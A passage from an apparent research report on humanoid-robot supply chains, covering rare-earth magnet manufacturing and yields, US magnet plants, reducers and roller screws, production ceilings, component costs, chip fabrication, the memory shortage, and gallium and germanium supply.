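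If a grain is a sphere 5 micrometres across and its shell is 0.5 micrometres thick, the shell makes up 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%, of the grain's volume. A magnet with dysprosium only in the shells therefore needs about half as much as one with the same concentration throughout each grain, in line with the saving Alden assumes. With a shell half as thick, it would need 27% as much.

The method works best in magnets up to a few millimetres thick, and many motor magnets are thin enough. Diffusion time rises with the square of the distance, so a magnet twice as thick takes about four times as long, and its centre may still have lower coercivity than its surface. For a factory outside China, buying the diffusion equipment may be a bigger problem than magnet thickness, because the IEA reports that there is only one supplier and the price is high.

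### Cutting, coating and magnetising

Wire saws and grinders cut the sintered blocks into plates, rings and curved segments. If the saw removes 0.3 mm and grinding takes 0.1 mm from each face, a plate 2 mm thick uses 2.5 mm of block, a loss of 20%. A 5 mm plate loses only 9%. Curved segments waste more than flat plates, so robot makers increase scrap when they design compact motors with thin, curved magnets.

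The cut pieces need a coating of nickel, zinc or epoxy, because moisture attacks the neodymium-rich film between the grains, which then fall out as powder. A pinhole or chipped edge in the coating is enough to start this. The last step is to magnetise the pieces with a short, very strong pulse of current through a coil. Magnetised pieces snap together and attract metal dust, so motor makers often fix the pieces to the rotor before magnetising them.

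### How much oxide a finished magnet takes

The next table shows what happens to a tonne of NdPr oxide in the factory. The yields are illustrative round numbers. The 30% cutting loss is similar to the amount of scrap USA Rare Earth expects to recycle.

| Stage | Assumed yield | NdPr left |
|---|---|---|
| NdPr in the oxide | – | 857 kg |
| Metal | 97% | 831 kg |
| Alloy flakes | 98% | 815 kg |
| Sintered blocks | 96% | 782 kg |
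| Cut pieces | 70% | 548 kg |
| Coated magnets that pass inspection | 95% | 520 kg |

At 282.5 grams of NdPr per kilogram of magnet, this makes 1.84 tonnes of magnets, enough for about 570 robots. Without losses, it would be enough for over 900. With the losses, the current oxide output of Lynas and MP Materials would cover 6.6 million robots a year instead of 10.8 million.

Recycling recovers much of the difference. If the factory gets back 90% of the NdPr in cutting waste and rejected magnets, the oxide it has to buy per robot falls from 1.77 kg to 1.28 kg. The factory then needs a plant that can process the cutting waste, which is wet, oxidised and mixed with cutting fluid.

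These losses make diffusion more valuable. If the factory melted all the dysprosium into the alloy, it would have to start with about 180 grams to get the 114 grams that one of Alden's robots would need in its finished magnets. If it diffused the dysprosium into the magnets after cutting, it would need about 60 grams, plus whatever remains in the coating residue.

### American magnet plants

American companies have announced far more magnet production than they have achieved. The Wire China puts the announced total at nearly 40,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets a year. That would be enough for about 12 million robots if every company kept its promises and no other industry bought any magnets. The table shows how far six projects had got by November 2026.

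| Plant | Start | First magnets | Sales | Capacity now | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, Fort Worth, Texas | Construction from April 2022 | Trials in January 2025 | Due to begin by the end of 2026 | Ramping up | About 1,000 t in the original plan |
| MP Materials, Northlake, Texas | Groundbreaking planned for 2026 | Late 2028 at the earliest | None | None | 10,000 t |
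| Vulcan Elements, Durham, North Carolina | Company founded in 2023 | Plant opened in 2025 | Military and other customers | 10 t | 10 t |
| Vulcan Elements, Benson, North Carolina | Announced in November 2025 | Due in early 2027 | None | None | 10,000 t |
| USA Rare Earth, Stillwater, Oklahoma | Site opened in March 2025 | Early 2025 | First blocks sold in September 2026 | 600 t | 1,200 t in 2027, later 10,000 t |
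| ReElement and POSCO, site not named | Venture announced in June 2026 | Pilot output due in late 2027 | None | None | No figure for magnets |

The ReElement project is a $200 million venture with the South Korean company POSCO, which will hold the majority and run the plant. Read's *A Major Shift in America's Supply Chain* reports that the plant will have capacity to process 3,000 tonnes of rare earth material a year in a first phase and 6,000 in a second, but these are not tonnes of magnets. Noveon Magnetics plans to make more than 2,000 tons of magnets a year in San Marcos, Texas. e-VAC Magnetics, the American arm of the long-established German magnet maker Vacuumschmelze, plans 2,000 tonnes in Sumter, South Carolina.

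Even the column for current capacity overstates output. USA Rare Earth warns that its 600 tonnes of capacity does not indicate actual production. *USA Rare Earth (NASDAQ: USAR) starts Serra Verde shipments* (Hupp, 2026) reports that the company's total revenue was $3.0 million in the third quarter of 2026. An industry executive quoted by The Wire China thinks a plant with 10 tonnes of capacity could earn about $2 million a year, or $200 per kilogram. At that price, $3.0 million would buy 15 tonnes of magnets, a tenth of the plant's quarterly capacity. Some or most of the revenue may again have come from metal.

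USA Rare Earth also sold an unfinished product in September. The buyer, a materials manufacturer, took sintered blocks. These still need to be cut and coated, and the motor manufacturer must approve them. The company plans a second finishing line for early 2027 and hopes to sell finished prototypes to several customers before then.

The small plant was quick and cheap to equip. Vulcan's chief executive, John Maslin, says all the machines cost less than $10 million. The company traced the origin of every part to make sure China could not cut off its supply of spares, such as copper wheels for the strip caster. Benson will be a thousand times larger, and running it will be different from running a plant with about 50 employees. When The Wire China visited in February 2026, a year before the planned opening, work to double the size of the building had not begun.

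Experienced people are scarce at every plant. Vulcan is hiring from the powder-metal, steel, battery and aerospace industries, which use similar furnaces and presses. The new workers' experience should help with the equipment, but they still have to learn how the alloy behaves.

If all the announced plants opened, they would also compete for the same NdPr oxide. At the yields above, making 40,000 tonnes of magnets a year would take about 22,000 tonnes of oxide, or 16,000 with recycling. Lynas and MP Materials together produce about 11,600 tonnes a year, and Japanese magnet makers want part of that.

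Demand may also be too small to fill all the plants. Jack Lifton, co-chairman of the advisory group Critical Minerals Institute, puts US needs at 17,000 tonnes, of which 10,000 go into petrol cars, 5,000 into electric cars and 2,000 into defence. Vulcan's estimate implies a market of about 40,000 tonnes. The two figures may cover different things, since many magnets enter the country inside finished products. Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* describes a slow market despite more than $5.8 billion in active and proposed projects. A million robots a year would add 3,250 tonnes of demand, which would help one plant but not fill them all.

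### Testing the estimates for construction and qualification

Harvey Kaye, executive chairman of the mining company US Critical Materials, says magnet factories take two to four years to build and another two to three to qualify for defence use (Gulf News' *Rare-earth push stalls*). That makes four to seven years in total. Kaye wants government purchases and faster permits, so he has some reason to stress delays, but his estimate for construction fits the American cases fairly well.

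MP Materials offers the most complete record. It agreed to supply General Motors in 2021 and began construction in April 2022, according to S&P Global's *US could limit dependence on China for rare earths within three years* (2025). Trial production started 33 months later. In January 2025 the company planned to deliver its first magnets by the end of that year, but by then it had only just made magnets on its commercial equipment. Griffin reports that the company has since completed qualification and expected to ship saleable magnets in the last quarter of 2026. That would be about four and a half years after construction began and about a year later than planned.

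Qualification took up about a year of that time, counting from the first magnets made on commercial equipment, or almost two years, counting from the first trials. Both are below Kaye's figure, but General Motors is a carmaker and had an agreement with MP Materials before the factory existed. A supplier without a committed customer would probably need longer.

USA Rare Earth made its first batch of magnets in early 2025 (*USA Rare Earth commissions new magnet production line at Oklahoma plant*). In March 2026 it announced that the commercial line was ready and that it could begin filling orders in the second quarter (USA Rare Earth, 2026). It made its first sale in September, about a year and a half after the first batch, while still working on finished prototypes. Two years or more looks realistic for qualification here.

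Vulcan is the exception. *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that the company opened its first plant within about two years of its founding and was supplying magnets for an Army drone programme by September 2026, about a year and a half after the plant opened. Defence qualification can therefore take less than two years, at least for some products. Small drones are cheap and their motors are easy to test, whereas a magnet in a fighter jet has to work for decades. Robots probably fall in between, since a joint motor has to last for years but its maker can test it quickly and replace it if it fails.

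Most of the next plants have shorter schedules than MP Materials' first plant did. Vulcan allows about 16 months from announcement to opening at Benson, and ReElement and POSCO allow about 18 months to pilot output. These schedules look optimistic because MP Materials, which has already built one magnet factory, expects Northlake to take until late 2028, although Vulcan saves time by expanding an existing building.

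Sales also take time to build after approval. Ryan Corbett, MP Materials' chief financial officer, expects magnet sales to stay modest and uneven until the second half of 2027. Customers first use up the magnets they have in stock, then introduce the new ones in one vehicle programme or factory at a time.

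## Motors, gears, screws and robot factories

A finished magnet is only one part of an actuator. Companies outside China make all the other parts, but a few are so hard to make precisely that they could limit how many robots anyone can build.

### Building an actuator

The stator starts as electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon rolled into sheets about 0.2 to 0.35 mm thick. The motor maker stamps toothed rings out of the sheet and stacks them. In a solid block, the coils' changing magnetic field would drive currents that heat the steel. An insulating coating on each sheet blocks most of these currents, and halving the sheet's thickness cuts the energy they waste to about a quarter. Thin sheets matter in robot motors because the magnetic fields change quickly. With 10 pairs of magnetic poles, a motor turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute goes through 500 magnetic cycles a second.

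A winding machine fills the gaps between the teeth with enamelled copper wire. Fitting in more copper lowers the resistance, so the coils produce less heat. The rotor, with its magnets, has to spin a fraction of a millimetre from the stator without touching it. Robot makers often buy these two rings as a frameless motor, which has no shaft or housing, and build them directly into the joint.

The rotor drives a reducer or a screw, and a bearing on the output side carries the weight of the limb. An encoder measures the rotor's angle, and many joints have a second encoder on the output side to detect play or twist in the gears. A 17-bit encoder distinguishes 131,072 positions per turn, about three thousandths of a degree apart. Transistors on the drive board switch the battery's current on and off thousands of times a second to feed the right coils.

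*Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody currently produces or winds humanoid actuators in the United States. This may be slightly overstated, because The Body Problem's *Sinew*, a newsletter article based on trade data and company filings, reports that the American company Figure AI designs its own motors and actuators and assembles its core technology in California. The United States may mainly lack the ability to make the motor parts inside the actuators. Bethel and colleagues say American firms cannot make some of these parts even in research quantities.

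### How reducers and roller screws work

In a strain wave gear, also called a harmonic drive, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin-walled steel cup with teeth around its outer rim. The plug bends the cup into an oval, so the cup's teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug turns the cup backward by two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

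The strain wave gear is compact and has almost no play, but every motor turn flexes its steel cup twice. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, that is 36 million flexes in 100 hours, and any impurity in the steel can start a crack. a16z's *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* calls the gear simple but deceptively hard to make.

A planetary reducer has a central sun gear, several planet gears around it and an outer ring gear. If the ring is fixed, the gear ratio is 1 plus the number of ring teeth divided by the number of sun teeth. A 12-tooth sun and a 76-tooth ring give 7.33 to 1, the ratio in the forearm of *RAIPAL* (2026), a humanoid arm design. RAIPAL's upper arm uses a more complex planetary gearbox with two ring gears. Its 22 to 1 ratio is a compromise between high-ratio gears and quasi-direct drives.

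In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around inside a ring of pins. With 40 pins and 39 lobes, each turn of the shaft moves the disc back by one lobe, so the reduction ratio is 39 to 1. Many lobes share the load, so the gear withstands shocks well. The RV reducer, common in large robot arms, adds a planetary gear stage before the cycloidal one. EVSINT's *Industrial Robot Reducer Comparison* (2026), a vendor's guide, recommends strain wave gears for wrists and light loads and RV reducers for heavy base joints.

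Some joints use a planetary roller screw to turn rotation into a straight push. The motor turns a threaded shaft or nut, and threaded rollers between the two carry the load. Ignoring friction, the force is 2π times the torque, divided by the distance the screw advances per turn. A torque of 1 newton-metre and an advance of 5 mm produce about 1,260 newtons, enough to lift almost 130 kg. Ball screws work similarly and cost less, but rollers touch the thread at more points, so they can carry more load in the same space.

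### Micrometre tolerances, grinding machines and steel

Small errors in a gear become larger ones at the robot's hand. In a shoulder gear with a radius of 25 mm, 7 micrometres of play at the teeth corresponds to one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, and can move a hand 60 cm away by 0.17 mm. Errors also shorten a part's life, because a planet gear or roller thread that stands a few micrometres too high carries more than its share of the load.

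Manufacturers usually cut gears and screws from soft steel and then harden them. Hardening distorts the steel, so they grind most parts to their final shape afterwards. Gears typically need alloy steels containing chromium, nickel or molybdenum, and bearings and screws need very clean high-carbon chromium steel. The thin cup of a strain wave gear is difficult to grind, so manufacturers rely more on accurate cutting and careful heat treatment. Temperature also affects accuracy, because a 100 mm steel part grows by about 1.2 micrometres for each degree Celsius it warms.

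Established makers of gear-grinding machines include Reishauer in Switzerland, Kapp Niles in Germany and Gleason in the United States. American factories produce about $1.1 billion of grinding machines of all kinds a year, and the country imports about $140 million, according to The Body Problem. But these totals are a poor guide to the supply of machines that gear makers need. About 99% of the imported machines, by number, are simple sharpeners without computer control. Across all machine tools, the United States ranks fourth in output but 25th of 29 countries relative to the size of its economy.

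China also depends on foreign equipment and parts. Cheung (2025), in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, reports that Chinese robot companies feel held back by their reliance on foreign machine tools. *The Body Problem* cites a US congressional commission's finding that China imports about 90% of its ball screws and 70% of its precision actuators. The actuator figure presumably covers more than humanoids, since Humanoid.guide puts China's share of humanoid actuator assembly at over half.

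Some tolerances may be tighter than robots need. Bethel and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically measured how much play or uneven torque a robot's software can correct before the robot performs worse. If software can correct quite a lot, more factories could make usable gears.

### How many humanoids today's parts would allow

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one humanoid. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and the robot in the calculation has six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots a year. The result is the same for cycloidal reducers, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot.

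| Part | Humanoids a year if they received all current output |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal and RV reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would not exhaust them.

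Humanoid makers have to share precision gears with other buyers. *Interact Analysis Examines Market Outlook for Gearboxes and Geared Motors* (Mou, 2026) reports that robots of all kinds accounted for only 35% of precision-gear revenue in 2025. With a tenth of all planetary and cycloidal reducers, humanoid makers could build 50,000 robots a year. The 90,000 robots that Bank of America expects in 2026 would need 18% of the planetary reducers in Denain and Rivière's count.

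The estimated ceiling for strain wave gears could be too high. The Body Problem reports that one Harmonic Drive plant in Japan had a capacity of 220,000 units a month in 2022, or 2.6 million a year. If that were the company's entire output, and half the world's, there would be enough gears for about 440,000 humanoids a year. The real number is probably higher, because the company has other plants and Chinese production has grown. Still, strain wave gears might run short about as early as the other reducers.

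The number of parts per robot is also uncertain. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published VerWey's primer, told US regulators that estimating demand for robot components is nearly impossible, partly because there is no standard parts list.

### Dexterous hands lower the ceiling

The calculation assumes a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière say that Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, whereas McKinsey counts 50 in both hands together. McKinsey's count seems more likely, because *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the technology, lists a design with 25 actuators in each forearm, or 50 in total.

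With 12 million strain wave gears made each year and a ceiling of 1 million robots, there are 12 gears per robot. The table shows the effect of adding one gear for every hand actuator.

| Hand design | Strain wave gears per robot | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hands | 12 | 1 million |
| 50 actuators in the two hands | 62 | 190,000 |
| 100 actuators in the two hands | 112 | 110,000 |

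Many hands use small screws or tendons instead, so the real reduction could be smaller. But finger gears are much smaller than those in other joints, and existing factories may not be equipped to make them.

Hands also wear out. The survey reports that the forearm was the most common point of failure when Figure tested its robots at BMW. Hand makers advertise lifetimes of around 300,000 cycles, but the survey estimates that industrial work will require at least a million. A hand that closes every ten seconds for 16 hours a day would reach 300,000 cycles in 52 days. Unless hands last much longer, replacement hands could use more small gears and motors than new robots do.

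Simple hands may be good enough for the first large markets. Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require full dexterity, and that better software has let robots with basic grippers do precise tasks.

### Robot factories and output in 2030

A robot factory needs a building, production lines, test equipment and trained workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with ample money could open one in China in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Similar projects in the West usually take more than two years, but converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

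Robot factories need relatively little space. Agility Robotics aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year in a 6,500-square-metre factory in Oregon. Denain and Rivière assume that it will achieve 60% of this, or about one robot per square metre a year, similar to a car factory. At that rate, making a million robots a year would require about a square kilometre of factory space, equal to two of Tesla's largest plants, and 4,000 to 12,000 workers. The estimate is based on Agility's plans; the Oregon factory currently makes only about 150 to 500 robots a year.

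Chinese companies are already working toward a similar scale. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* describes a line in Foshan that assembles a humanoid every 30 minutes and is meant to produce 10,000 a year, which would require running about 14 hours every day.

Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for robots suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding parts production. Denain and Rivière consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. Applying growth rates from past demand shocks, such as wartime mobilisation, gives a higher range of 10 to 30 million.

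Reducers account for much of the difference. The forecast is that reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand. Quadrupling would raise the ceiling from 500,000 to 2 million robots, so making 3 million would require faster expansion or fewer reducers per robot. The forecast with a surge is that output could grow 10 to 30 times. Reducer factories don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do, and Chinese producers are willing to invest heavily for low profits.

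McKinsey is more cautious about strain wave gears, because new capacity requires specialised tools, measuring equipment and lengthy qualification. It considers roller screws an even greater risk because they have few suppliers, long delivery times and few substitutes.

### Whether reducers hold back Western robot makers

*The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, by Alden, draws on research with Amelia Michael for its view that reducers do not hold back Western robot makers. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* identifies Alden and Michael's joint paper as *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026).

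Michael and Alden find that Japanese and European companies hold about 85% of the market for traditional industrial robots. They conclude that robot makers can usually buy major components from the United States, Japan, Europe or other allies, although Chinese suppliers are much cheaper and expanding quickly. Their findings concern an industry that makes about 570,000 robot arms a year, so they don't establish that allied suppliers could supply parts for millions of humanoids.

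The disagreement with Denain and Rivière is mostly about scale. They count 22 reducers per humanoid. Figure's California factory has capacity for 12,000 robots a year, which would need about 264,000 reducers, less than 2% of the 17 million the world makes annually. A million humanoids a year would need 22 million, more than the world makes. Alden and Michael are probably right about the Western industry today, when its leading companies ship at most a few hundred robots a year. Reducers would become a constraint once annual production reached the hundreds of thousands.

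### Suppliers outside China and their thin profits

The next table lists some of the main suppliers. The market shares for gears and screws come mainly from Humanoid.guide, and those for bearings, encoders and drive boards from McKinsey.

| Part | Suppliers outside China | Market position |
|---|---|---|
| Strain wave gears | Harmonic Drive (Japan, United States, Germany) | 50 to 85% of the market |
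| RV reducers | Nabtesco (Japan) | 65% of the market |
| Roller screws | SKF (Sweden) | Western firms have 47% of precision screws |
| Bearings | Producers in Japan and Germany | Japan 25%, Germany 20% of capacity |
| Encoders | Producers in Japan and Germany | Japan 30%, Germany 15% of capacity |
| Drive boards | Elmo (Israel), Synapticon (Germany) | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% of capacity |
| Force sensors | ATI (United States), OnRobot (Denmark) | Few suppliers |
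| Whole actuators | Schaeffler (Germany) | Europe's main volume producer |

The higher figure for Harmonic Drive is from *The Body Problem*, and the two estimates may define the market differently. Zane Robotics' *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers* reports that Chinese strain wave gears now compete with foreign ones, but that Chinese RV reducers still lag because of problems with materials and manufacturing.

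Price is the bigger obstacle for new Western suppliers. Humanoid.guide puts the Chinese cost advantage in actuator parts at 30 to 70%. Evan Beard, who runs the American robot maker Standard Bots, told Congress that Chinese component suppliers are rumoured to have profit margins of 4% (Standard Bots' *CEO Evan Beard To Congress*). At that margin, a $100 million factory with yearly sales of $100 million would take 25 years to earn back its cost. This is weak evidence, since the margin is a rumour and Beard was asking for federal support, but CSET also finds that slim margins discourage new component makers.

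Robot makers' profits vary more widely. Michael's *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics* puts the median margin of Chinese industrial robot makers at just under 1%, compared with over 4% for the whole industry. Unitree, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, has a gross margin of about 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Gross margin doesn't subtract costs such as research and marketing. After all costs, Unitree's profit was about 16% of its revenue in 2025, judging by figures in Fortune (2026).

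### What a humanoid costs without Chinese parts

The parts for a humanoid robot cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, according to a widely repeated estimate. The investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) attributes the estimate to Morgan Stanley research and gives the higher figure as nearly $130,000. The passage containing these figures dates them to 2025 but does not specify the robot's design or the number built, both of which strongly affect the price of parts.

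Morgan Stanley's public article *Humanoids* gives different figures because it estimates the cost of a whole robot. It puts this at about $200,000 in high-income countries in 2024, falling to $50,000 by 2050. In lower-income countries that use Chinese suppliers, the cost could fall to $15,000. The bank therefore expects a large price gap between the two groups of countries to last for decades.

Other evidence suggests that the minimum is below $46,000. ChoZan's *Robot Components in China* gives about $35,000 for a robot with mostly Chinese parts in 2025. Unitree's average price is about $25,000, so if its 60% gross margin applies to humanoids, each one costs about $10,000 to make. Unitree's robots may be smaller and simpler than the one in Morgan Stanley's estimate.

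The gap in selling prices is also smaller than the gap in parts costs. The estimate implies that Chinese parts are about 65% cheaper, but Morgan Stanley found that Chinese robots are on average at least 20% cheaper than foreign ones, according to Fortune. Many foreign robots contain Chinese parts, which would narrow the difference, and prices also include software, assembly and profit.

Western companies have responded to these costs in different ways. Tesla reportedly buys actuators, gears and roller screws for Optimus from Chinese companies, according to The Body Problem. Five of Tesla's suppliers won approval in February 2026 to build factories in Thailand, which would move some production out of China but leave it under Chinese ownership. Figure designs and assembles most of its own hardware and accepts higher costs for now. Boston Dynamics is developing actuators with the South Korean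 car-parts maker Hyundai Mobis, hoping that car-industry production methods will lower the price.

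## Chips, power equipment and their materials

A humanoid robot contains two main kinds of chip. Cheap microcontrollers and power transistors run the joints, and a computer with an AI chip interprets camera images and plans movements. VerWey judges that off-the-shelf electronics have more than enough computing power for most current robots. The robot has to control its balance on board, because it could fall while waiting for an answer over a network. Companies train the software in data centres, which some robots also use for slower tasks, such as planning a long job. Robots therefore need a second supply chain, which runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as China.

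### From quartz to a finished chip

Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals. Furnaces remove the oxygen with carbon, and chemical plants then purify the silicon until fewer than one atom in a billion is an impurity. Wafer makers melt it in a crucible at just over 1,400°C, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a single crystal 300 mm across, which they saw and polish into wafers. Impurities in the crucible would get into the crystal, so the crucible's inner layer has to be exceptionally pure quartz. Most of this quartz comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina. A hurricane halted work at both mining companies there in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks, and manufacturers had enough stock to avoid a chip shortage.

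A chip factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, and then etches or adds material in the areas the pattern leaves exposed. The size of the smallest detail, R, depends on the wavelength of the light, λ, the width of the cone of light the optics can collect, NA, and a process factor, k:

R = k × λ / NA

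With k at 0.3, the best machines that use ordinary ultraviolet light (wavelength of 193 nanometres, NA of 1.35) can print details of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet machines (wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, NA of 0.33) can print details of about 12 nanometres. They produce this light by hitting some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, and focus it with mirrors because glass absorbs it. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it depends on German companies for the mirrors and lasers.

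An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. The factory then tests the chips and sends them for packaging, which connects them to a base with electrical contacts. Packaging an AI processor for data centres also involves placing stacks of memory right beside it. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, mount the finished processors on circuit boards and assemble the servers.

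| Step | Leading producers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | Belgium, Norway (mines in the United States) |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers | Japan, Taiwan |
| Light-sensitive films | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Nikon and Canon for older types | Netherlands, Japan |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
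| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan |
| Optical links between servers | Innolight, Eoptolink | China |

China's role is larger in simple chips, including the kinds that control motors. In October 2025, carmakers ran short of basic components from the Dutch company Nexperia after China blocked exports from the company's Chinese packaging plant. Nexperia made many of the wafers in Europe but relied on that plant to finish them. Robot makers could face a similar shortage of transistors that cost a few cents each.

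### How long chip plants take to build

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, four and a half years later. The table compares this plant with others. The dates for the unfinished plants are the companies' own targets.

| Plant | Announced | Construction began | Production | Construction to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first plant | May 2020 | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |
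| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18, first phase) | – | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | About 2¼ years |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | November 2021 | April 2022 | December 2024 | About 2¾ years |
| Micron memory plant, Idaho | September 2022 | October 2023 | First wafers in mid-2027 | About 3¾ years |
| SK Hynix memory packaging plant, Indiana | April 2024 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2029 | About 3 years |

In Taiwan, TSMC builds new plants next to existing ones, using contractors who move from one project to the next. In Arizona, it had to train builders and bring in technicians from Taiwan to help install the equipment. It blamed a shortage of skilled workers for a delay of about a year. TSMC also initially had to send wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

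The plant in Indiana will have the opposite gap. It will only package and test memory, and SK Hynix will continue to make the wafers in South Korea, according to Hardware Compass' *SK hynix* (2026). If shipments from South Korea stopped, the plant would soon run out of wafers to package. The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) reports that the plant will cost more than $4 billion and that its clean rooms should start operating in the second half of 2028.

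### The memory shortage

Demand for memory chips, for example, is now growing faster than factories can expand. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a common type of computer memory, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

The main cause is demand from AI data centres for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so switching a wafer to HBM removes more memory from the general market than it adds for AI. SK Hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each. All three acknowledge that they favour HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

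Manufacturers also have reasons to expand cautiously. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes part of the shortage to large producers putting profit ahead of volume. They remember the last glut, when in early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock (TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*). A new plant takes at least two years to build and equip (CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*), so a company that orders one during a boom may open it during a slump.

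High profits are now overcoming some of this caution. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 80%. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. It has brought forward the timetable for its large Yongin site by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet the demand it expects (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

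Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by two years or more. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, doesn't expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028. Some investors fear that the new plants could create a glut by then, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). SK Hynix has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because the prediction encourages customers to sign long contracts. Some relief in 2028 is plausible, since plants begun in 2025 and 2026 should be producing by then, but AI demand could absorb their output.

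Until then, small buyers are in a weak position. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Chen says Team Group's suppliers do not deliver enough even under contract, so the company buys the rest on the open market at 30 to 50% above the contract price. A company that builds a few thousand robots a year has even less influence over suppliers than Team Group.

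### What gallium and germanium do

Some chips and optical parts need materials other than silicon. Gallium arsenide, unlike silicon, turns electricity into light efficiently, so manufacturers use it in lasers and light-emitting diodes. It also works well at radio frequencies. Gallium nitride withstands stronger electric fields than silicon, so a transistor made from it can be smaller, switch faster and waste less energy. Such transistors are useful in server power supplies and in the drive electronics of robot joints.

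Fibre makers add germanium dioxide to the core of an optical fibre to raise the glass's refractive index, so that light hitting the edge of the core reflects back inside. Germanium metal is transparent to infrared light and makes good lenses for thermal cameras. Fibre is the largest use of germanium in the United States, followed by infrared optics, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

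China produced 99% of the world's newly extracted gallium in 2025, about 900 tonnes of a world total only slightly higher (Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*). Germanium figures are less reliable because most producers don't publish their output. *Challenges and Opportunities in Hydrometallurgical Recovery of Germanium from Coal By-Products* gives world production as 140 tonnes in 2021 and China's share as 93.5% in 2022, while other estimates put the share at just over two-thirds. China's ban on selling either metal to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

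### Why supply responds slowly to price

Nobody mines ore for gallium alone, because bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains an average of only 50 grams of gallium per tonne. An alumina refinery dissolves bauxite in hot caustic soda and then makes the aluminium settle out as a solid. Some of the gallium stays in the liquid, which the refinery reuses, so the concentration builds up. If the refinery has the equipment, it can capture this gallium on a resin and turn it into metal by electrolysis. Producing 100 tonnes of gallium takes at least 2 million tonnes of bauxite.

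Germanium comes from zinc refining and from the ash of certain coals. *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts* calculates that zinc producers recovered about 7 grams of germanium per tonne of zinc in 2016. Seven grams was worth about $10 at the average 2023 price of $1,392 a kilogram, and $29 at the 2025 price of $4,100. If zinc sells for $3,000 a tonne, that increase adds only 0.6% to a typical producer's income. The gain is larger at mines with germanium-rich ore, but whether they operate usually still depends on zinc prices and costs.

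The zinc company Nyrstar suspended mines in Tennessee in November 2023 because zinc prices had fallen and costs had risen, according to the USGS. The mines' concentrate had been a source of germanium, but they stayed closed through 2025 even as the germanium price tripled. Nyrstar also decided to halt its zinc smelter at Budel in the Netherlands at the end of November 2026 because of energy costs (The Northern Miner's *Nyrstar halts Dutch zinc smelter over energy costs* (2026)).

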